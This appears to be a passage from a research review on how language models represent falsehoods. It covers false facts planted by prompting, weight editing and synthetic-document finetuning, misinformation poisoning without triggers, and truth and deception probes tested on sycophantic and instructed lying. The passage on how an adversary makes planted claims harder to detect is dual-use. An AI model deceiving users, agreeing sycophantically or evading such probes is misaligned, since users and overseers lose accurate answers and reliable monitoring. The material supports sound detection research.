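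In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated honest mistakes by adding wrong equations, modelled on common human errors, to mathematics problems that the tested models could otherwise solve. Accuracy fell by between 13% and 66%, depending on the model, and by a similar amount (16% to 65%) when they told the models to follow everything the user wrote. Even when they told the models to correct mistakes, accuracy fell by between 10% and 72%. The models were small or are now old, and the study didn't examine their activations, but it shows that a user can cause this kind of failure without intending to deceive.

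A direct test would compare users' real mistakes from ordinary conversations with false claims planted deliberately about the same facts. Researchers would match the two groups on plausibility and on how confidently the user states each claim. They could then find the attention heads that carry the planted claims, switch those heads off, and count how many right answers return in each group. A large difference between the groups would be surprising.

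## Falsehood planted through training

An adversary who gets the Cape Town claim into a model's training data doesn't need to control the prompt. The claim is then in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so it can't be stopped by deleting a passage from the prompt or blocking the model from copying it. If the model still handles the claim differently from facts it learned normally, the difference should be visible in its activations.

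Most of the evidence comes from researchers who plant false facts, for instance to make a model treat a safety test as real use. They control tens of thousands of documents about a single claim, probably more than most adversaries could.

### Three ways to plant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and then tried three methods:

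- Prompting, where Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- Mechanistic editing, which alters MLP weights directly so that a subject leads to a different answer.
- *Synthetic document finetuning*, where a language model writes news articles, textbook chapters and other documents that treat the claim as true, and the researchers continue training on them. They used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

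One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Prompted and finetuned models both used claims like this in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, while finetuned models usually defended it. Edited models did poorly on most tests.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer an explanation for why edits are shallow. They studied two common editing methods, ROME and MEMIT (Slocum and colleagues used a descendant of MEMIT). In three models, they searched for weights that support edits regardless of the fact being edited. When they zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights, the models again favoured the original answer for 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. The edits seem to make later layers attend too strongly to the new signal, which suppresses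 the old fact without erasing it.

This kind of tampering therefore leaves a mark that doesn't depend on the particular claim. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) had already defined the task of detecting edited facts from a model's activations or output probabilities. But neither ROME nor MEMIT checks whether the new answer is true, so a developer who used them to make a correct update, such as replacing Wolf with Shapiro, should leave the same mark as an adversary.

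### What truth probes detect

To compare planted claims with ordinary knowledge, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements that put unrelated subjects into broad categories, such as classing a Colombian airline as a company (true) or a plant (false). They then tested the probe, which read layer 35 at the last token, on multiple-choice questions about each planted claim. A question counted as a success for the planted claim only if the probe scored the planted answer as true and the real one as false.

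Most claims planted by prompting or finetuning had high success rates, but the most blatant ones did not. When the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false, the rates fell more for prompted claims than for finetuned ones.

A probe trained on ordinary truths could easily miss a feature that only planted claims have. Slocum and colleagues therefore also trained an *adversarial probe* to find any direction that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. To save computation, they used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and they used synthetic documents to plant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model. They then added 20 facts they hadn't planted, for a total of 60. They trained the probe at layer 15 on 59 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every fact.

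The planted true facts are a control. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting anything the model had learned from synthetic documents or had learned recently (Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that training order can leave a trace). The table shows the results for finetuned claims.

| Plausibility | Example of a planted claim | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's President Assad failed | Missed all of them |
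| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected them |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected them |

When the researchers removed the planted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, though it still largely classified two of the five as true. It still missed all the claims about events after the cutoff. So some planted claims can be recognized as products of synthetic training but not as false.

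Slocum and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the claims the probe missed linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge. A probe tested on a left-out fact can only use a direction it learned from the other 59. If claims about recent events shared a distinctive feature, the probe would have had only a handful of examples to learn it from. It would also miss any nonlinear difference. Still, the researchers looked specifically for a difference and couldn't find one for the most plausible claims.

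### Why blatant claims stand out

A model whose training data ended before December 2024 has learned nothing about how the uprising ended, so learning that it failed is much like learning any other piece of news. Slocum and colleagues also chose surprising real events, so the false version often seemed more likely beforehand.

The inverse square law of gravity, by contrast, appears in textbooks and in many calculations about planets and satellites. Finetuning can change a model's answer to a direct question about the law without changing everything else it has learned that depends on the law. The model trained on an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as a mistake when asked to find errors in a text.

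Blatant claims therefore probably stand out because the model still holds the right answer, or much of what implies it. Other kinds of falsehood also differ in whether the model holds the right answer. A model that picked up the inverse cube law from careless web pages would have the same conflict between the false law and its other information, even though no adversary planted it.

The probe may also be detecting how implausible a claim sounds, whether or not it is true. To check this, researchers could plant facts that sound implausible, such as the fact that teaching at Oxford began before the Aztecs founded their capital. If the probe classified these as false too, it would be detecting implausibility.

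### The style of the documents

To find out what the adversarial probe was using, Slocum and colleagues compared the direction of a similar probe with features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the best-matching features related to falsity, including one that responds to conspiracy theories and another that responds to mistakes such as naming Toronto as Canada's capital. Several planted claims resemble conspiracy theories, including one that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall.

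Other features have less to do with falsity. One responds to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to travel around the moon. Two others respond to normal or conventional things and push the probe toward "true". The synthetic documents contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and they often present the planted claim as unexpected but correct. The researchers suspect the probe partly relies on this pattern.

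The planted true facts should have controlled for style, because the same procedure produced the documents about them. But the control may be incomplete, since a language model may express more astonishment when writing about methane-absorbing concrete than about a familiar fact. The published comparison is with web text. Counting surprise words separately in the documents about true and false facts would show whether the control worked.

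### Whether uncertainty gives a planted claim away

Further training on a falsehood might leave the old answer and the new one competing within a model. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this in *Layer of Truth* by continuing to train four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 facts. They varied the share of texts that gave a false version, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and above 55% when at least 90% were.

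The share of answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. Churina and colleagues conclude that the training replaces facts instead of making the model less certain. But this measure can't rule out uncertainty, because a model that gave "tiger" a probability of 55% and "cheetah" 45% would count as having given a clear answer.

Copying the last token's vector from an untouched model into a poisoned one restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best in the upper layers. Since the restored answer came from the untouched model, the result doesn't show that the poisoned model still had the fact.

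### Counting words for falsity

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens to look for signs that Qwen3-8B registers a claim as false. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced the lens earlier that year in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Davide and Collovà also used it to look for right answers inside models that gave wrong ones.

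The lens estimates how a vector in the middle of the network influences the vectors at the end. For layer $\ell$, it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_\ell^t$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final}}^{t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average is over many texts and positions. Each entry of $J_\ell$ measures how much a small change to one number in $h_\ell^t$ typically changes one number in $h_{\text{final}}^{t'}$. Researchers multiply a vector by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into word probabilities. The logit lens skips the multiplication, as if the remaining layers did nothing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the Jacobian lens still works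 mainly with single tokens, so it may miss properties that no single word expresses.

Sutradhar and Roger put a claim in the system prompt, between tags marking it as a fact. At each layer, they listed the lens's ten top-ranked tokens just after the claim and counted how many were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average number of these words per list in layers 16 to 28.

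| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words per list |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | False claims planted in other models | 0.324 |
| Finetuned on about a thousand tagged claims | New false claims | 0.013 |
| Finetuned on about a thousand tagged claims | True claims | 0.010 |

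In the original model, a false claim produced about one falsity word for every two lists, while a true claim produced almost none. Finetuning the model on a false claim lowered that claim's rate to the original model's rate for true claims. The results barely changed when Sutradhar and Roger refitted the lens to each finetuned model, so a mismatched lens doesn't explain the drop.

Finetuning on one false claim also lowered the reading for others, from 0.534 to 0.324, so some of the drop is not specific to the trained claim. The last two rows come from a model trained to treat anything inside the tags as true. For another set of false statements placed outside the tags, the reading was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in models trained this way. Inside the tags, the trained models' reading was at most 0.01. The signal therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained to treat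 a statement, not only on whether the statement conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

The original model's reading differs from the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose standard probe scored most prompted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts and took their readings at the end of an answer, whereas Sutradhar and Roger simply stated the claim and took theirs at the end of it. Both results may be correct, because a model could represent a bare claim as false when it first appears and still represent an answer based on a persuasive prompt as true.

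Sutradhar and Roger warn against trusting a measure after training a model to satisfy it. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for acting on the planted claim without mentioning, even in its written reasoning, that the claim came from the prompt. The model could learn to stop mentioning the prompt without treating the claim as any more true. They looked at the activations partly because the reward didn't include the falsity count. That count would also become unreliable if a developer trained a model to keep it low.

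Even without such training, the count is only a rough guide. The rewarded model was less likely to maintain claims with higher counts through two rounds of challenge from a user (a rank correlation of −0.37), but there was no such relationship before the reward training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also cautions that words read through the lens don't show that the model uses the corresponding information.

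### A trace of training that says nothing about truth

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that finetuning on a single topic affects how a model processes unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after finetuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averaged differences into words and used them to steer the finetuned model. For a small Gemma model trained on false baking advice, the differences yielded the word "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model began writing about a cake-baking method.

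The researchers compared activations in 33 finetuned models with those in the original models. They gave the differences to another language model, which had to work out what each finetuned model had been trained on. It identified the general subject in 91% of cases when it could also ask the original and finetuned models up to five questions. Without the activation differences, it identified the subject in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

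Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts. The others included one trained on number sequences that made it favour cats and six trained to give hints about a secret word. Their training also left readable traces. A trace can therefore show that a model was trained on cake baking without showing whether the baking advice was wrong.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces mainly to overfitting. The training documents are all about the same topic, so a constant slight bias towards that topic helps the model predict them. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten synthetic documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the investigating model could no longer reliably identify the topic. The extra text also made some models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

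This method requires a copy of the model from before the finetuning, which an investigator who receives only the poisoned model may not have.

### Decisions that change while the answer stays right

All these methods start from a claim or topic that the investigator can test, and most check whether planting worked by asking the model about the claim directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show that false training can still affect a model that answers correctly. Their false documents contain no special phrase (a trigger) that later switches the falsehood on.

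Researchers trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with models trained on the same number of true statements. They tested both groups in a game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of the cards, and a fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers.

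One experiment with a small Qwen model covered 33 cases, each pairing a country with a training run. When asked directly, the model still favoured the true capital in 15 of them. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed the model's pick from the true capital to the planted one. The model had favoured the true capital only narrowly, as its lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token.

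Conversely, eight models trained on more false statements preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but in the game they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

Training a model on the right facts afterwards doesn't always undo the damage. In three runs, poisoned models given this correction went back to preferring the true capital at least 96% of the time, but won only 10.8% of their games, slightly less than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same correction. The poisoned models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They were no longer following the falsehood, since only 25 of 825 games ended with the planted capital. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones instead of replacing them, models kept most of their ability to win the games.

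Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of them.

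The study shows that a planted claim can affect much more than the answer it was meant to change. It measured only outputs, so it leaves open whether planted claims about capitals have a distinctive form inside the model.

### Whether the adversary leaves a mark

These studies show no effect of an adversary on the model beyond the effects of what the claim says, how plausible it is and how the model was trained. As argued earlier, the adversary's motive is outside the model, so it could affect the model only through one of these factors.

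The evidence for a separate mechanism is also weaker than for falsehoods planted in the prompt. Only one intervention, the mask of Holmov and colleagues, singles out planted answers, and it works on direct edits, which an adversary with access only to the training data can't make. For finetuned claims, the evidence comes mostly from probes and other readouts. The most plausible claims look like ordinary knowledge in these readouts, which suggests but doesn't prove that the model also recalls them in the ordinary way.

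An adversary can make a planted falsehood harder to detect by choosing a believable claim about a recent event and mixing it into varied text. A company that finetunes a model only on its own accurate product manuals would probably leave a much clearer trace.

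## Whether one truth signal covers every kind of falsehood

When Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, it scored most claims finetuned into the model as true. This was a test of *transfer*, in which researchers train a probe on one kind of falsehood and test it on another without retraining. If a probe trained on invented answers also detected outdated ones, the two kinds of falsehood would share a signal, but they might still have different causes.

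Researchers usually report transfer as a grid of AUROCs, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. If an AUROC is far below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, so it still detects something related to truth but with the wrong sign.

### The dispute over negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to use a model's activations to distinguish true statements, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", from false versions with another number. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B. At the best layer, accuracy on the unseen topic averaged 83%, ranging from 70% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. But many of the false statements were absurd ("The zebra uses flying for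 locomotion"), and Servedio and colleagues found it hard to extend the result to answers the models wrote.

According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Marks and Tegmark showed that truth has a linear structure in several families of models, with a direction that works across distinct kinds of fact. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Ying and colleagues list this among several results against a single truth direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler then offered a way to reconcile these findings. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarizes it, truth occupies a two-dimensional space, and one dimension depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

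A made-up example shows how this could cause the failure. Suppose activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, but the signs swap if the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements could add the two numbers, which gives +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones. On negated statements, the same sum gives −1 for true statements and +1 for false ones, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The first number alone separates true from false in both cases, and training on both kinds of statement would reveal it.

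### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues ran a much broader test on Llama-3.3-70B. They had another model write about 1,200 statements, half true and half false, for each of four types of truth. The types were definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes), logical (99 is less than 100) and fictional (Peter Pan can fly). For a fifth type, ethical truth, they took 4,000 short examples from an existing collection.

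They also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, the model first answered multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. A user who claimed expertise then asked the same questions and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted that as a lie, because it contradicted the answer the model gave without pressure. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then violate the user's expectation, so the researchers labelled them as lies.

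| Training set | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

Probes therefore transferred well between the five types of truth but barely worked on either kind of lying. The 0.28 is partly due to the labels. A probe that detects literal truth in the expectation-inverted set learns to label true statements as lies, and it will do the same on other datasets.

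When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single set. They conclude that a model contains a spectrum of truth directions, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work on a single type.

To find directions specific to one type of truth, they first deleted the general directions and those shared by several types, then trained a new probe on each type separately. These probes still worked well on their own type but were close to chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased the information that linear probes could use for one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own type, but transferred to some types and failed on others.

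### What success and failure can show

A probe can fail to transfer even when a general truth direction exists. In the example with negated statements, the probe failed completely although one number tracked truth throughout. Nothing in its training data favoured that number over a mixture of the two numbers. Formatting can also affect transfer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly when the statements appear in a chat.

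Jayabahu demonstrated the problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B gave rivals the wrong bit every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000. The aliasing is perfect because, with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may only read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu doesn't claim that earlier transfer failures have the same explanation, but the game shows that a very low score doesn't mean the model no longer represents the truth.

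Successful transfer can mislead too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject transferred perfectly to two other subjects. But all the lies used the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

A probe trained jointly on several kinds of falsehood can work even if the model represents each kind separately. Suppose one number in the activations tracks truth in factual statements and stays at zero otherwise, and a second number does the same for sycophantic lies. A probe that adds the two numbers will work on both sets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of narrower ones. The joint probe's success therefore shows that one detector can cover every kind of falsehood it was trained on, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model has a single representation of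 falsehood.

A stronger test would be to train a probe on every kind of falsehood except one and test it on the kind left out. The closest available result for sycophancy is discouraging, because probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.62 on it.

### Comparing the probes' directions

Earlier work had taken low cosine similarity between probes as evidence that truth has several unrelated representations. Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with one that takes account of how much the activations vary along each direction:

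$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. They call the measure *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*. The two made-up probes from earlier had weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the first number in the activations had a variance of 100 and the second 0.01. Their ordinary cosine was −0.92, but the new measure gives $(100-0.25)/(100+0.25)$, or 0.995.

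Across pairs of sets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2=0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test set ranks its examples almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first will rank them well too. In simulations with artificial data and no language model, the measure still explained at least 95% of the variation. The measure corrects a misleading comparison, but it adds little evidence about mechanisms beyond the transfer results. It also requires a probe trained on the new kind of falsehood, so it can't predict transfer to a kind without labelled examples.

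Chat training seems to weaken the link between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models before chat training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, a similar gap between the directions appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so the gap depends partly on how they trained the probes.

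Ying and colleagues also tested whether steering Llama-3.1-8B along these directions changes its answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the narrow directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 5%. Steering along the general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, probably because that direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy narrowed it even more. The effect was smallest on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already preferred. These results give no sign that the model uses a general truth signal to choose its answers.

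### Lies told for different reasons

Researchers here count an answer as a lie only if the model's other answers show that it has the right information. Deception experiments therefore leave out ignorance, which is involved in many confabulations. They test whether one signal covers the different reasons a model might contradict what it would otherwise say.

Researchers often build deception probes from *instruction pairs*. They tell a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, give it the same statement in both cases, and train a probe to distinguish the two. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested such a probe on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, but individual scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984.

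They then tried many other instruction pairs, including 16 aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each set raised it to 0.797. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so some of the gain is probably luck. Luck can't explain all of it, because the best probe on one half of a set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

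The 16 probes don't necessarily detect 16 different signals. Their scores fell into four clusters. In a further test on artificial examples, the probe for a given kind of deception ranked among the top three probes for that kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

Instructed and uninstructed deception are a clearer case of partial overlap. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where the prompt told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive with cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the uninstructed cases had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones, while the best AUROC for training on instructed cases and testing on uninstructed ones was 0.918. The directions for the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. But probes trained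 on instructed cases could not tell types of deception apart in the uninstructed ones, correctly identifying only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. Without steering, responses to the uninstructed prompts averaged a fabrication score of 6 out of 100. Adding the direction from instructed deception raised this to 85, while the direction from uninstructed deception raised it only to 46. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect uninstructed deception (0.604). The best signal for detecting deception in this model therefore differs from the best one for producing it. The study covers a single model, and Luikham's explanations for the asymmetries are tentative.

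Lies about knowledge are especially hard to detect, because a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues examined responses in which models say "I do not know the answer" to hazardous questions. This is sometimes true, but in other cases the model has shown elsewhere that it can answer. Checking only whether a Llama model's response denied knowledge separated its lies from its honest responses with an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. A probe could therefore appear to detect lies when it only recognizes denials.

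To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only responses with identical wording. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions based on deceptive role-play then did no better than random directions at the middle layer. A different direction, based on whether the model could answer a question, separated lies from honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third. In these cases, the probe needed to detect whether the model held the right answer, the same distinction that cuts across the user's four categories.

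*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) also found evidence that sycophancy and other falsehoods share components. It ranked the attention heads in twelve models by how differently they behaved when a user stated a right or a wrong answer, and again by how differently they behaved on true and false statements. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

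Pandey may have found better transfer than Ying and colleagues because the two studies use different comparisons. Pandey's probe distinguishes prompts where the user is wrong from prompts where the user is right, whether or not the model goes on to agree. This makes it close to an ordinary true-or-false probe, so its success on true and false statements is less surprising. Ying and colleagues examined activations from the model's own answer, after it had agreed with the user or kept its original view.

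Pandey also switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, which raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). The heads evidently help keep this model from agreeing with users' false claims, but it judges isolated statements about as well without them. The experiment doesn't show that sycophancy and other false answers share a cause.

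### Two routes to a detector's verdict

A single probe may also use different information in different cases. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues studied this in twelve models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Suppose a model answers "Columbia" when asked for the capital of South Carolina, and a probe uses the activations at the answer to classify the answer as right or wrong. Luo and colleagues blocked attention from later tokens to the key words in the question, which here are "capital" and "South Carolina". They called a case *question-anchored* if this changed the probe's classification and *answer-anchored* if it didn't.

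The text of the answer stays the same throughout, so the experiment identifies routes by which a probe detects an error but doesn't show how the model produced the answer. Cheang and colleagues instead measured how blocking attention from the subject affected the model's own prediction.

Sorting cases by whether the probe's verdict flips will almost always produce two groups, even if there is only one mechanism. If the probe gives one answer a 51% chance of being false and another a 99% chance, a small disturbance can flip the first verdict but not the second. The case for two routes therefore depends on other evidence.

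Luo and colleagues measured *saliency*, an estimate of how much each attention link affects the probe's error, by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to that weight. On two question sets, the distribution of saliency for the links from the question had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. Unlike the flip test, this method didn't force the cases into two groups.

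But the low peak could have a simpler explanation. For the loss function they used, the gradient with respect to the probe's raw score $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}=p-z$$

where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that the answer is false, and $z$ is 1 if it is false and 0 if it isn't. If the probe is right with 99% confidence, the gradient has a size of 0.01. If it is undecided, the size is 0.5. The second case would have 50 times the saliency even if both verdicts depended on the question equally. The peak near zero may therefore contain many cases that the probe classified correctly and confidently.

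The other evidence comes from replacing the key words in a question with those from another question. Luo and colleagues did this only for right answers, which the change should make look wrong. Verdicts flipped much more often in the question-anchored group, and replacing random words had less effect. This supports the distinction, but they had already sorted the cases by the flip test, so the question-anchored group may simply contain more verdicts close to the threshold. Matching the groups on the probe's initial probability would test this.

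Question-anchored cases were more often answered correctly and involved more popular subjects, so the distinction may partly reflect how well known the subject is. It is still useful for detection. With Llama-3-8B, Luo and colleagues strengthened or weakened attention to the question according to the predicted route, which raised the detector's AUROC from 0.887 to 0.940 on one question set and from 0.702 to 0.791 on another.

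Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, also found that the best detector depends on the type of error. Semantic entropy was effective for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones, which contradict the input. A method based on attention to the input was better suited to intrinsic hallucinations.

### Changing the language or the questions

A falsehood signal that is specific to a kind of error should survive a change of language. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested this with English questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and their Arabic translations. It also used HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Its detector was a small neural network trained on statistics such as how much activations change between layers and how confident the model is in each token, so it is not directly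 comparable with a linear truth probe.

The table gives AUROCs. In each pair, the test set is the same and only the training set differs.

| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA: trained on Arabic / English | HalluScore: trained on HalluScore / Arabic TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 / 0.507 | 0.636 / 0.545 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.789 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.657 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 / 0.780 | 0.570 / 0.718 |
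| Ministral-8B | 0.794 / 0.634 | 0.691 / 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 / 0.667 | 0.762 / 0.706 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 / 0.734 | 0.798 / 0.865 |

A detector trained in English worked about as well in Arabic for Phi-4-mini, and nearly as well for Aya and Qwen2.5. It performed at or below the level of guessing for ALLaM and SILMA, the two models designed mainly for Arabic. The English and Arabic questions were translations of each other, so a different mix of subjects can't explain these failures. They show that transfer can fail because of how a model represents a language.

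For four of the six models, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA provides clearer examples. But the largest gains are unreliable because the models answered few HalluScore questions correctly, and an AUROC based on so few correct answers can change a lot by chance. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are what a detector would get by labeling every answer false if only 9 of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers and 12 of Aya's were correct.

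### The missing comparisons

None of the studies discussed here trained a probe on one of the user's four kinds of false answer and tested it on another. In the main transfer study, the researchers supplied both the true and the false versions of most statements, so those falsehoods weren't the model's own errors. The table lists the closest evidence for each pair.

| Pair | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
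| Confabulation and stale knowledge | Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to separate confabulations from answers like Tuchel, but didn't test transfer or include answers like Wolf |
| Confabulation and contradictory training data | Pham and colleagues compared people with one and two biographies, but included nobody about whom the model had to invent an answer |
| Confabulation and adversarially induced falsehood | Simhi and colleagues separated errors after misleading prompts from errors where the model lacked the answer |
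| Stale knowledge and contradictory training data | Hossain and colleagues studied cases that were both at once |
| Stale knowledge and adversarially induced falsehood | None |
| Contradictory training data and adversarially induced falsehood | Churina and colleagues mixed true texts with planted false ones, so their cases were both at once |

A probe trained to detect confabulations would probably miss ordinary stale answers. If a model's training data ended while Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania, the model would likely represent "Tom Wolf" as the true answer, and the probe should score it as true. This failure wouldn't be evidence of a second mechanism, because the model could have recalled Wolf the same way it recalls a correct answer.

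## The case for one underlying failure

If a model recalls a governor who has left office in the same way as one who is still there, the user's four kinds of false answer may not need four explanations. At its strongest, the argument for a single failure runs as follows:

1. A language model produces true and false answers by the same computation, which turns what it learned in training and what the prompt contains into probabilities for the next token.
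2. Nothing in that computation compares the answer with the world.
3. Training rewards a model for answering rather than declining, so it answers even when it has no good basis for doing so.
4. Whether a false answer is invented, outdated, disputed or planted depends on the training texts, the prompt and what has happened since.
5. The four kinds are therefore one failure, answering without a good enough basis, in different circumstances.

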